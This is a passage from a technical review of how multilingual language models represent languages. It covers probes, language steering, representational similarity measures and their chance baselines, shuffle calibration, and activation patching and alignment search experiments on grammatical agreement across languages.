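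In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), Libovický and colleagues hypothesised that a hidden state consists of a language component, roughly constant across sentences, and a neutral component for meaning. Subtracting each language's mean should then leave only the meaning. When they did this, the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was their translation rose from 77.6% to 83.8%. But a probe still identified the language 85.3% of the time, so subtracting the means did not make the hidden states neutral. Doing the same to static word vectors, which ignore context, reduced the probe's accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance for the 44 languages in that test.

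Even the fall to chance is poor evidence of neutrality. If all languages have the same mean and equally many sentences, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives every language the same probability, whatever the hidden state. Whatever $A$ is, its average contribution to the correct language's score is zero, and the variation it adds to the scores only raises the loss. The probe would fall to chance even if the languages still differed in, say, how widely their hidden states were spread. By the same reasoning, 85.3% is surprisingly high, and some difference between the means probably survived the subtraction. A fair test after centring needs a nonlinear probe.

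Libovický and colleagues also note that centring requires knowing the language in advance. The network itself may also not do the subtraction. Centring would move the Italian values of 15 and 25 to −5 and +5, where they would match the English ones, but later layers would still receive the original values, which would be no more interchangeable than before.

### From decoding the language to changing it

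In *Steering the Language Axis*, published in August 2026, Arnav Srivastav tests whether the direction that reveals the language also controls it. For each layer, Srivastav takes the hidden states at the last token of parallel English and Chinese sentences and picks the principal component $d$ that best separates the two languages. Steering replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha\Delta d$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the languages along $d$. With $\alpha = 1$, this moves an average English state to the Chinese average along that one direction.

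The study covers seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts toward Chinese at layer 18 with $\alpha = 5$ made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same size. Steering Chinese prompts toward English left 0.1% of the characters Chinese, compared with 86.6% after a random push. Setting $\alpha = 5$ takes the hidden state far beyond its normal range, but $\alpha = 1$ was enough to switch the output from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20. The random control is somewhat lenient, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most directions the network uses. A push of equal size along a topic direction would be a harder comparison.

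Removing the direction had much less effect than adding to it. Without intervention, Chinese prompts gave 89.0% Chinese characters. That share hardly changed when Srivastav removed the direction in early or middle layers, but removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a causally useful part of a broader representation of language. Removing one direction is therefore not enough to make a hidden state language-neutral.

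Moderate steering changed the language in which Qwen 3.5-2B reasoned but preserved much of the content. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 92.0% without steering. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese 98.0% of the time and its score fell to 80.5%, mostly because some responses contained no valid answer. Of the responses with a valid answer, 92.5% were correct. With strong steering, the model produced Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer.

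These results fit a network like the imagined Network B, which has a tag for the output language alongside a shared representation of everything else. But Srivastav finds the direction using ordinary sentences, where the model should continue in the same language it has read, so the direction may represent either the input language or the output language. Prompts in Italian that ask for an answer in English would separate the two, because probes for the input and output languages would then be trained on different labels.

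## What similarity scores show

A similarity score needs no labels, unlike a probe, which tests for one property that a researcher has to label in advance. The researcher runs $n$ English sentences and their Italian translations through the model and stores the hidden states of one layer in two tables, $X$ for English and $Y$ for Italian, with a row for each sentence and a column for each dimension. The score is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how well the tables match. It is quick to compute and easy to plot layer by layer, but a score of 0.8 can mean strong agreement or none at all, depending on the measure, the number of sentences and the number of dimensions.

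### The measures

The researcher first subtracts each language's average hidden state, so every column of $X$ and $Y$ in the formulas below has mean zero. The resulting scores therefore can't show whether the Italian states as a group lie far from the English ones.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the English columns and a weighted sum of the Italian columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

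$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,w'} \ \text{corr}(Xw,\ Yw').$$

It then finds a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The score is the average of the $\rho_i$ or of their squares. It stays the same under any invertible linear map of either table, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a score with this invariance is useless when there are at least as many dimensions as sentences. With that many columns, some weighted sum of them can fit anything, so every pair of tables gets the same score. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA designed to be less sensitive to noise. SVCCA applies CCA only to the directions along which the hidden states vary most. PWCCA keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of $X$.

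Kornblith and colleagues recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. An equivalent calculation takes the dot product of every English sentence with every other English sentence, does the same for Italian, and measures how well the two lists of dot products agree. CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling, but not uneven stretching.

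Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, ranks all pairs of English sentences by the distance between their hidden states, ranks the Italian pairs in the same way, and correlates the two rankings. Mutual nearest neighbours (mutual kNN) looks only at short distances. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ English sentences closest to sentence $i$, and $N_Y(i)$ the corresponding set in Italian, the score is

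$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

| Measure | What leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | rotation and uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the same subspace survives the first step |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | rotation and uniform scaling |
| RSA, with ordinary distances | anything that keeps the order of the distances |
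| Mutual kNN | anything that keeps each sentence's set of nearest neighbours |

These differences can be large. Suppose the English hidden states vary equally and independently in 100 directions, and the Italian states are identical except that one direction is stretched tenfold. CCA is still 1, but CKA falls to about 0.20. Now suppose the stretched direction is the same in both languages, but the other 99 directions in English are unrelated to the other 99 in Italian. CKA is then 0.99. If the stretched direction only tracked sentence length, CKA would be close to 1 even though the two languages had no representation of meaning in common.

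### A perfect score without shared units

In the imagined Network A, an English sentence has the hidden state $(m, 0)$ and its translation has $(0, Rm)$, where $R$ is a rotation. Rotations preserve dot products, so CKA is exactly 1, although the two languages share no units. Every other measure in the table is also 1.

Separately trained networks come close to this case. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares models that each learned a single language. Their last layers had an average CKA of 0.71, but for a given sentence in the first model, the closest hidden state in the second belonged to the translation only 0.2% of the time. Fitting a rotation raised this to 88.7% and left CKA unchanged, because CKA ignores rotations. This property makes CKA suitable for comparing two networks, but it is a drawback when comparing two languages within one network.

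### Is BERT an interlingua?

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) used a similarity score, PWCCA, to test whether multilingual BERT has an interlingua. Their paper, *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, used 15,000 XNLI examples in 28 languages, 14 of which they added by machine translation. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and developers often use the marker's final hidden state as a summary of the whole input. Singh and colleagues compared the marker's hidden states across languages at each layer.

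Similarity between languages fell steadily with depth, except for a jump at the last layer, and fine-tuning on XNLI did not change this. Grouping the languages by their scores at layer 6 produced a tree that resembled the one linguists draw, with Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek together despite their different scripts. The paper concluded that BERT divides its space between languages instead of bringing them together, especially at deeper layers.

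A tree of languages built from similarity scores is weak evidence that a network represents each language in a separate region. The tree only requires some pairs of languages to have more similar representations than others, which could be true even if all the representations were very similar. PWCCA also can't show that languages occupy separate regions, because it subtracts each language's mean representation before comparing them.

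In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, Del and Fishel (2021) tried to explain why other researchers had found the opposite trend in the same model. They compared English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French, using 10,000 examples per language pair. They tried three measures and represented each sentence by either the start marker or the average over all its tokens.

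| Sentence representation | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | similarity falls with depth | rises | rises |
| Average over tokens | rises, less clearly | rises | rises |

Singh and colleagues had used the only one of the six combinations in which similarity falls.

Del and Fishel used simpler tests to find out which trend to believe. In the first five layers, the markers of a sentence and its translation had a cosine similarity close to 1, but so did the markers of two random sentences. Del and Fishel also checked how often the nearest of the 10,000 foreign sentences was the translation. With the marker, accuracy was almost zero in the early layers and still about 30 percentage points lower than with the token average in later layers. The marker evidently contains very little about the sentence in the early layers, so the high similarity at the start of Singh and colleagues'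 falling curve is not a sign of shared meaning.

This is a convincing criticism of using the start marker. Del and Fishel's case against PWCCA is weaker, because they prefer SVCCA and CKA partly for agreeing with studies of the model's behaviour. If researchers choose a measure because it gives the expected answer, its agreement adds little evidence. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) offers a more independent reason to doubt PWCCA. It tests whether measures respond to differences that affect what a probe can read from BERT, and PWCCA did worse than CKA on both of the paper's language tasks.

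Del and Fishel also found that similarity depends on the language. They computed CKA for 378 pairs of languages in multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R. Most languages had similar representations in the middle layers, but those of Urdu and Hindi differed greatly from the rest, and those of Swahili and Thai may have too.

### Low scores where transfer works

A year later, *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022) showed that CKA can also be a poor guide to how well a model transfers between languages. Del and Fishel trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian, differing only in where they normalise their hidden states. After fine-tuning on English, all three scored 72% on XNLI in French and between 70% and 72% in Bulgarian. But in one version, CKA between languages dropped to about zero in the middle of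 the network and stayed there through the last layer. A second training run gave the same result.

The languages still had fairly similar representations in those layers. For more than half of the English sentences, the French translation was still the nearest neighbour out of 10,000, and SVCCA and PWCCA were between 0.5 and 0.8. Del and Fishel suspect that a few directions with very high variance, different in each language, lowered CKA. That would be consistent with the example above, in which one direction was stretched.

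Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) had the same concern and deliberately produced such failures in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, describes two of their results. In the first, they moved a single example in one of two identical sets of hidden states. This brought CKA close to zero, although a classifier could separate the classes as well as before. An example that lies far enough from all the others dominates the dot products, so CKA measures little else. In the second, they altered several layers of a network so that the CKA scores between them took values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour hardly changed.

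A CKA score, whether high or low, is weak evidence by itself of how a network works, but it can still help rank pairs of languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studies how much a model benefits from examples in one language when doing a task in another. CKA between the two languages tracked this benefit much better than their linguistic similarity did. Both CKA and the benefit may simply reflect how much text the model has seen in each language, but the score could still help a researcher choose a source language for the examples.

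#### Comparing unit by unit

Del and Fishel's alternative to CKA is average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). For each unit, it correlates the activations on the English sentences with those on their translations, and then averages over the $d$ units:

$$\text{ANC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\,\text{corr}(x_i, y_i)\,\right|,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th columns of $X$ and $Y$. This makes sense only within one network, where the same unit exists for both languages. Unlike CKA, it would catch Network A. Each of that network's units is constant in one of the two languages, so it has no correlation to contribute. In the version of XLM-R where CKA had failed, ANC found similarity in the deep layers too.

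The absolute value is a mistake, though. Del and Fishel argue that the next layer can reverse a negative correlation with a negative weight, but that layer applies the same weight to both languages. If a unit's activation rises for English plurals and falls for Italian ones, no single weight can give both the same effect, yet the unit counts as perfectly aligned. Wilie and colleagues' formula omits the absolute value.

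They applied ANC to 31 languages, 18 with a lot of training text and 13 with little, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5). Correlations were highest between languages with a lot of text, and higher between languages of the same family or region than between others. The effects of these factors are hard to separate because 14 of the languages are European, probably including many of those with the most text. Even so, this unevenness counts against saying that such a model has one interlingua for all its languages, so they proposed a common core with fragments outside it.

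To measure membership of the core, Wilie and colleagues put the hidden states of all languages into one space and look at the $k$ nearest neighbours of each sentence. For a language $\ell$, the bridge score $B_\ell$ is the share of its sentences whose neighbours include at least $\tau$ other languages. The reachability score $R_\ell$ is the share of the other languages that turn up as neighbours of any of its sentences. The interlingual local overlap is their harmonic mean:

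$$\text{ILO}_\ell = \frac{2 B_\ell R_\ell}{B_\ell + R_\ell}.$$

Models trained on mathematics problems in a single language lost overlap in their early layers and did worse in other languages. Freezing those layers preserved the overlap and improved the results.

However, the definition does not require a neighbour to be a translation, or even to be about the same subject. If a model turned every sentence into random noise, the nearest neighbours would come from all 31 languages and the overlap would be close to 1. The score therefore measures how thoroughly languages mix, and it needs to be paired with a test of whether the neighbours mean the same thing.

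### What unrelated data score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated data can score far from 0, although on most measures it should score near 0.

Suppose that $X$ has $d_x$ columns and $Y$ has $d_y$, that all the columns have variance 1 and are independent of one another, and that nothing connects the two tables. The covariance between one column of $X$ and one column of $Y$ should be zero. In a sample of $n$ sentences it is a little above or below zero by chance, and its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ pairs of columns. If $C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ is the table of all these covariances, then

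$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the numerator of CKA. Each accidental covariance is tiny, but there are millions of them.

For the denominator, take Gaussian data with $d$ columns in each table. The expected value of $\lVert X^\top X/(n-1)\rVert_F^2$ is $d + d(d+1)/(n-1)$, where the first term comes from the columns' real variances and the second from chance. The same is true of $Y$. Dividing one by the other gives

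$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d + d(d+1)/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

A model with 4,096 dimensions, tested on 1,000 sentences, would thus score $4096/5096 \approx 0.80$ even with no shared representation. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 would take about 78,000 sentences.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, then for Gaussian data $d$ gives way to roughly

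$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If one of 100 directions has a hundred times the variance of each of the others, $r$ is only about 4. Researchers therefore can't infer the baseline from the model's size and have to measure it.

The baseline can also differ between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the middle layers of the English and Uzbek models had a CKA of 0.80, and those of the English and Amharic models 0.81. The baseline scores, computed with the sentences shuffled so that none was paired with its translation, were 0.25 and 0.41. Amharic looks slightly closer to English than Uzbek does on the raw scores, but it is clearly further away relative to the baselines.

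Width also inflates CKA when there is a real relationship. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of tables whose true CKA is $\rho^2$, for example 0.25, and prove that for a fixed number of sentences, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. A wider model can therefore score higher than a narrower one even if it shares no more between its languages.

Mutual kNN has a much lower baseline. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, a sentence's $k$ Italian neighbours are a random selection from the other $n-1$ sentences. Each English neighbour has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being among them, so the expected score is

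$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With ten neighbours and 1,000 sentences, this is 0.01, whatever the number of dimensions.

A mutual kNN score can't be interpreted without $k$ and $n$, because it also depends on how large $k$ is relative to the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score trivially reaches 1 when $k$ approaches the size of the whole collection. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the same study found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger collections if $k$ is fixed, but stays stable if $k$ grows in proportion. The drop with fixed $k$ is expected, because the ten nearest of 1,000 sentences may only share a topic, while the ten nearest of a million are likely to be close in meaning, which makes it harder for two models to agree on them.

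#### The best of many layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers give 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average one. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu + c\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean chance score, $\sigma$ bounds how widely the scores scatter around it, and $c$ is a constant. If the 1,024 scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would lie a little over three standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper networks still get an advantage that has nothing to do with what they represent. The same thing happens within one multilingual model if a researcher plots the score at every layer and reports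 only the peak.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for all this with a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired sentences, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Put the rows of $Y$ in random order, so that English sentences are paired with the wrong Italian ones, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times. They recommend at least 200.
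3. Sort the $K+1$ scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. Choose a significance level $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and take the score at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201.
4. Compute the p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s_{\text{obs}}$, divided by $K+1$.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

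$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.81 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.21 if the threshold is 0.81.

If a researcher reports the highest similarity score among many pairs of layers, they must repeat that selection for each shuffle. They apply one random order of the inputs to all layers of the second network, score every pair, keep the highest score, and set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the result.

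Gröger and colleagues' calibrated scores stayed at zero on independent random data for every measure they tried. For CKA, the calibration also agreed closely with an existing correction derived algebraically. The calibration removed most of the CKA trend in earlier evidence that networks converge as they grow, but left the trend in mutual kNN.

The number of shuffles limits what the test can show. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits a map from other languages' hidden states to English ones and compares it with maps fitted to shuffled, wrongly paired sentences. The real map did better on all eight models. The check was worth doing, because an earlier method had failed it on four of six models. But the paper used only three shuffles per model, and beating all three gives a p-value of 1/4.

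The procedure also assumes that any sentence could equally well have been paired with any other. This is false if the collection contains several sentences from each article, in which case the researcher should keep each article's sentences together when shuffling.

### Controls for comparing languages

Shuffled pairs are a necessary but weak control, because shuffling breaks every connection between a sentence and its translation. The two usually share a topic, a rough length, and often names and numbers that look the same in both languages. Any of these may produce a score far above the shuffled baseline.

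A stricter control uses unrelated sentences in the same two languages, chosen to match on these surface features. The researcher could pair each English sentence about a football match with an Italian sentence about a different match, of similar length and with as many names. If these pairs score nearly as high as translations, the measure mostly reflects topic and form. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) addresses a similar problem statistically, with versions of RSA and CKA that first remove what the structure of the inputs can explain. An untrained network can also serve as a control when comparing languages, since any similarity it shows comes from the input and the architecture. Wu and colleagues used randomly initialised encoders in this way, as a lower bound, when they compared BERT models with CKA.

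A cross-language score should also be compared with the score for paraphrases within one language, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Even two English sentences with the same meaning don't have identical hidden states if their wording differs. Suppose that matched but unrelated sentences score 0.50 and translations score 0.78. If English paraphrases score 0.80, changing the language lowers similarity only slightly more than changing the wording does. If they score 0.95, changing the language lowers it considerably more.

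Wu and colleagues came close to this control by translating French sentences back into English and comparing the result with the original English. Machine translation tends to stay near the original wording, so this ceiling may be too high. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a paraphrase control, but it compares models' traces on the same question, not their hidden states. For every model and dataset, the traces agreed more closely between two English versions of a question than between English and another language. The study used only one paraphrase per question, so it could not measure how much the ceiling varies between rewordings.

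## What causal interventions show

A probe or a similarity score can find information in a hidden state that no later layer uses. To learn what a network does with its hidden states, a researcher has to change one and see what happens to the output.

### Patching and ablation

The most common causal intervention is activation patching, which copies part of a network's state from one run into another. Researchers can use it to test, for example, whether a model stores a subject's grammatical number in a form that works for both English and Italian.

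1. Run the model on "Gli uomini vicino al tavolo" and store the hidden state at "tavolo" after some layer, say the twelfth.
2. Run it on "The man near the table" and record the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word.
3. Run the English sentence again, but at "table", after layer 12, overwrite the hidden state with the stored Italian one. The remaining layers continue from there.
4. Compare the probabilities of "is", "are", "è" and "sono" with those from the normal run.

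For a source sentence $S$, a target sentence $T$, token positions $i'$ and $i$ and layer $j$, the third step sets

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S).$$

If "are" becomes the most likely next word, the patch has transferred grammatical number from Italian to English without changing the output language. If "sono" does, the patch has transferred the language too. If "is" remains the most likely, information about number may not have reached the patched token yet, or later layers may get the number from "man", which the patch didn't change. As a control, patching in the singular "L'uomo vicino al tavolo" should leave "is" as the most likely word. If it doesn't, the patch may simply be damaging the state.

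Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. The researcher sets a neuron's activation, an attention head's output or the value along a direction to zero, or to its average over many sentences, and measures what the model can no longer do. Elazar and colleagues performed an ablation when they deleted part-of-speech directions from BERT.

Ablation tests whether a part of the state is necessary for a behaviour. Patching from another sentence in the same language tests whether changing that part alone is enough to change the behaviour. Patching from a sentence in another language tests whether the two languages' values for that part are interchangeable.

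A network can use a component without needing it. If it stores two copies of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and can work from either, deleting one does not hurt its performance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence of something similar in language models, where normally inactive components take over when researchers ablate others.

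Two languages can also pass the first two tests on the same direction but fail the third, for example if they use different thresholds between singular and plural.

The table shows what the interventions do in the imagined networks. In each network, the researcher uses a number direction found in English. For Network C, this direction lies in the common block that no later layer reads.

| Intervention | Network A | Network B | Network C |
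|---|---|---|---|
| Swap values between two English sentences | verb changes | verb changes | no effect |
| Remove the direction from an Italian sentence | no effect | agreement fails | no effect |
| Swap values between two Italian sentences | no effect | verb changes | no effect |
| Put an Italian plural value into an English singular sentence | number left undecided | verb becomes plural | no effect |

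Interventions have the greatest advantage over decoding in Network C, where changing the unread block has no effect. Network B passes every test, so these interventions can't distinguish an interlingua from a pivot language. To tell them apart, the researcher still needs sentences that depend on a distinction English doesn't make.

### Learning where to intervene

Patching a whole hidden state moves too much at once, and patching single coordinates may miss what matters because the coordinates are arbitrary. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

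$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. If a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and tries to change the first input to true by copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The output remains "false", which could suggest that the network has no separate representation of its first input. But if the researcher first rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and copying the first coordinate changes the output to "true".

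Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation. It begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example that the model first works out the number of the subject and then chooses the verb. For a base state $b$ and a source state $s$, the intervention is

$$\hat b = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Rb + D\,Rs\big),$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the dimensions that are supposed to hold the number and zeros elsewhere. When there is only one such dimension, with direction $a$ of length one, this becomes

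$$\hat b = b + (a\cdot s - a\cdot b)\,a,$$

which is the swap that defined interchangeable values for a single direction. Training freezes the network and adjusts only $R$, by gradient descent, to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\,(c_k \mid x_k, \hat b_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the base input and $c_k$ is the output that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, such as "are" for a singular sentence given a plural value. The researcher then reports the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of new swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction.

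If every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this idea as a foundation for interpretability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes methods like DAS as "what-then-where" because researchers first choose a candidate algorithm and then search for it in the network. A high score therefore supports the candidate, but another algorithm might have scored just as well.

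Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Using DAS, they found a subspace that behaved, with 100% accuracy, like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But they could split it into separate representations of the two words, which showed that the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. A large subspace labelled "plural" could similarly be storing particular nouns, which is a good reason to prefer a single dimension.

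### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used ordinary patching to test whether a model can separate a concept from its language. Each of their prompts gives five single-word translations as examples, then a sixth word to translate. In the first experiment, the source prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt might ask it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the source to the target, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the most likely output depended on which layer was patched.

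| Layer patched | Likeliest output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The last row means little by itself, since near the end of the network a hidden state is almost the output already. The middle row is the important one because at those layers the last token's state already determines the output language, but the model has not yet retrieved the concept from the word it is translating. The patch therefore changes the language without changing the concept. This order, with language determined before concept, may be specific to translation, because Dumas and colleagues report that parallel work on recalling facts found the opposite order.

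They patched the last token of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones, to change the concept without changing the language. The model produced the Chinese word for "book" when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15. So the model can use a state computed from a German word when the prompt asks it to translate from French. But the patch copies the whole state at that token, which presumably also encodes that the word was German. The model could therefore be switching to separate machinery for translating German into Chinese.

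To try to rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept from five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and patched in the mean. They argued that averaging should preserve a common representation, whereas averaging separate representations should produce a state the model can't use. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect. The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B. In a further experiment, the models could also write a definition of the concept from the averaged state, slightly better than from a single language.

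This result doesn't exclude separate representations. An attention head applies the same matrix to everything it copies, so for a given attention pattern, its output for the average of five states is the average of its outputs for the five. A version of Network A could have a perpendicular block for each input language and a translator from each block into Chinese. The averaged state would then contain a weak copy of "book" in all five blocks. All five translators would map their copies to the same Chinese word, and errors specific to one language would partly cancel. The success of averaging therefore counts only against separate representations that interfere with one another.

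The experiments also cover only simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the sort of word they did not study.

### Grammar in fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues, writing in August 2026, intervene on much less of the hidden state. They use DAS to find a single direction that controls a grammatical choice in one language, then swap values along it between two sentences of another language. They study three constructions:

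- Number agreement, as in "The man/men near the cabinet is/are".
- The gender of a pronoun, as in "James/Mary lied because he/she".
- Filler–gap sentences, as in "I know that she saw the…" and "I know what she saw." After "that", the verb still needs an object. After "what", it already has one, so the sentence can end.

The tests cover 15 languages, with 12 used for number, 13 for gender and seven for filler–gap sentences. Not every language can be used for every construction. Chinese, for instance, doesn't mark number. All four models handle the sentences well, with at least 90% accuracy on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

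The researchers trained a direction in the residual stream for 100 steps at each layer and at three positions in each sentence, then tested it on 100 new sentence pairs. Their score, which they call odds, measures how much a swap raises the probability of the source sentence's continuation relative to how much it lowers the probability of the original sentence's continuation. They summarise each position by its best layer.

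Two controls test whether the direction has only the intended effect. The first keeps the sentence but replaces the continuations with unrelated words, so that "The man/men beside the car" is paired with "dog" and "run". A swap along a number direction shouldn't favour either word. The second applies a direction learned for one construction to another, such as a number direction to pronouns.

Transfer to other languages was significantly higher than both controls for every model, construction and position tested. Swaps worked in early layers at the subject, in middle layers at the following phrase, and in late layers at the last position, as expected if the model carries the information along the sentence.

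This is better evidence than a probe that transfers, because the direction changes the model's grammar in a language that wasn't used to find it. Network A and Network C's unread block would both fail this test. But the unrelated words are a rather easy control, since almost no grammatical direction should influence the choice between "dog" and "run". Running the same search on an untrained model would show how much of the score DAS can produce by itself.

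Both values in each swap also come from the same language, so the test doesn't establish that values from different languages are interchangeable. Dumas and colleagues move values between languages, but they move whole hidden states. A test for grammatical number would have to combine the two designs by putting an Italian value into an English sentence along one direction.

#### Grammar or translated words

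Because the templates in different languages are close translations of one another, Boguraev and colleagues consider whether a direction might match translated words without representing number. A model may align words with their translations, so a direction that makes "are" more likely than "is" might work in Italian only because it makes "sono" more likely than "è".

To check whether a direction depends on the verbs used in training, one experiment trained it on "is/are" and tested it on "has/have" and the equivalents in other languages. For number agreement, transfer remained significantly above both controls in every model and at every position, which is hard to explain if the direction only encodes a list of specific verbs. The same test could not be run for pronouns because most languages have no alternative pair to "he" and "she".

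For filler–gap sentences, transfer to the new continuations was significantly above the random-word control in only four of the 12 combinations of model and position. Boguraev and colleagues point to the smaller number of languages and to how they normalise the scores. Another possible reason is that one of the two original continuations is a full stop in five of the seven languages. A direction that makes a full stop more likely would transfer among those five without representing any grammar. It would also pass the random-word control, since neither "dog" nor "run" is a punctuation mark. The new continuations replace the full stop with a comma, and transfer becomes much less certain.

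Their second answer is that transfer declines with typological distance, the difference between two languages' grammars. They measure this distance using a database of syntactic properties and fit a regression that gives each model and each language its own baseline. At all nine positions, greater distance went with lower odds, and an increase of one standard deviation lowered the score by between 0.32 and 1.04. They argue that a translation dictionary would not produce this pattern.

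This argument is weaker because models may also align words better between similar languages. Boguraev and colleagues found that typological distance correlates with how many tokens and related words two languages share, and they did not have enough data to separate these influences. Transfer between languages with different scripts was still above the controls, so shared tokens can't fully explain it, but a model can also align translations that have no tokens in common. A stronger test would use nouns in the second language whose translations never appeared in training, or sentences with many more words between subject and verb.

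#### Shared or partly shared

If English and Dutch transfer well and English and Farsi less well, it isn't obvious that "shared" is the right word. Suppose each language has its own number direction. Let the English one be $a$, the Farsi one $a'$, the angle between them $\theta$, and the difference between a singular and a plural $\delta$. A swap along $a$ between two Farsi sentences changes the state by $\delta\cos\theta$ in the direction $a$. Later layers read Farsi along $a'$, so what reaches them is

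$$\delta\cos^2\theta.$$

When the two directions are 45 degrees apart, the swap makes half the intended change, and at 60 degrees it makes a quarter. Graded transfer is therefore what one would expect from directions that overlap but are not identical.

However, transfer could also be incomplete even when the two languages share a direction perfectly. DAS keeps any direction that works in English, and that direction may include a part that only English uses. High transfer is therefore stronger evidence for sharing than low transfer is against it. To test for a shared direction, a researcher could train a single direction on both languages. If it works as well in each language as that language's own direction, the languages share a direction. Network A would fail this test. A probe can find the direction $(w, Rw)$, which classifies both languages perfectly, but a swap along it moves the number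 only halfway in either language.

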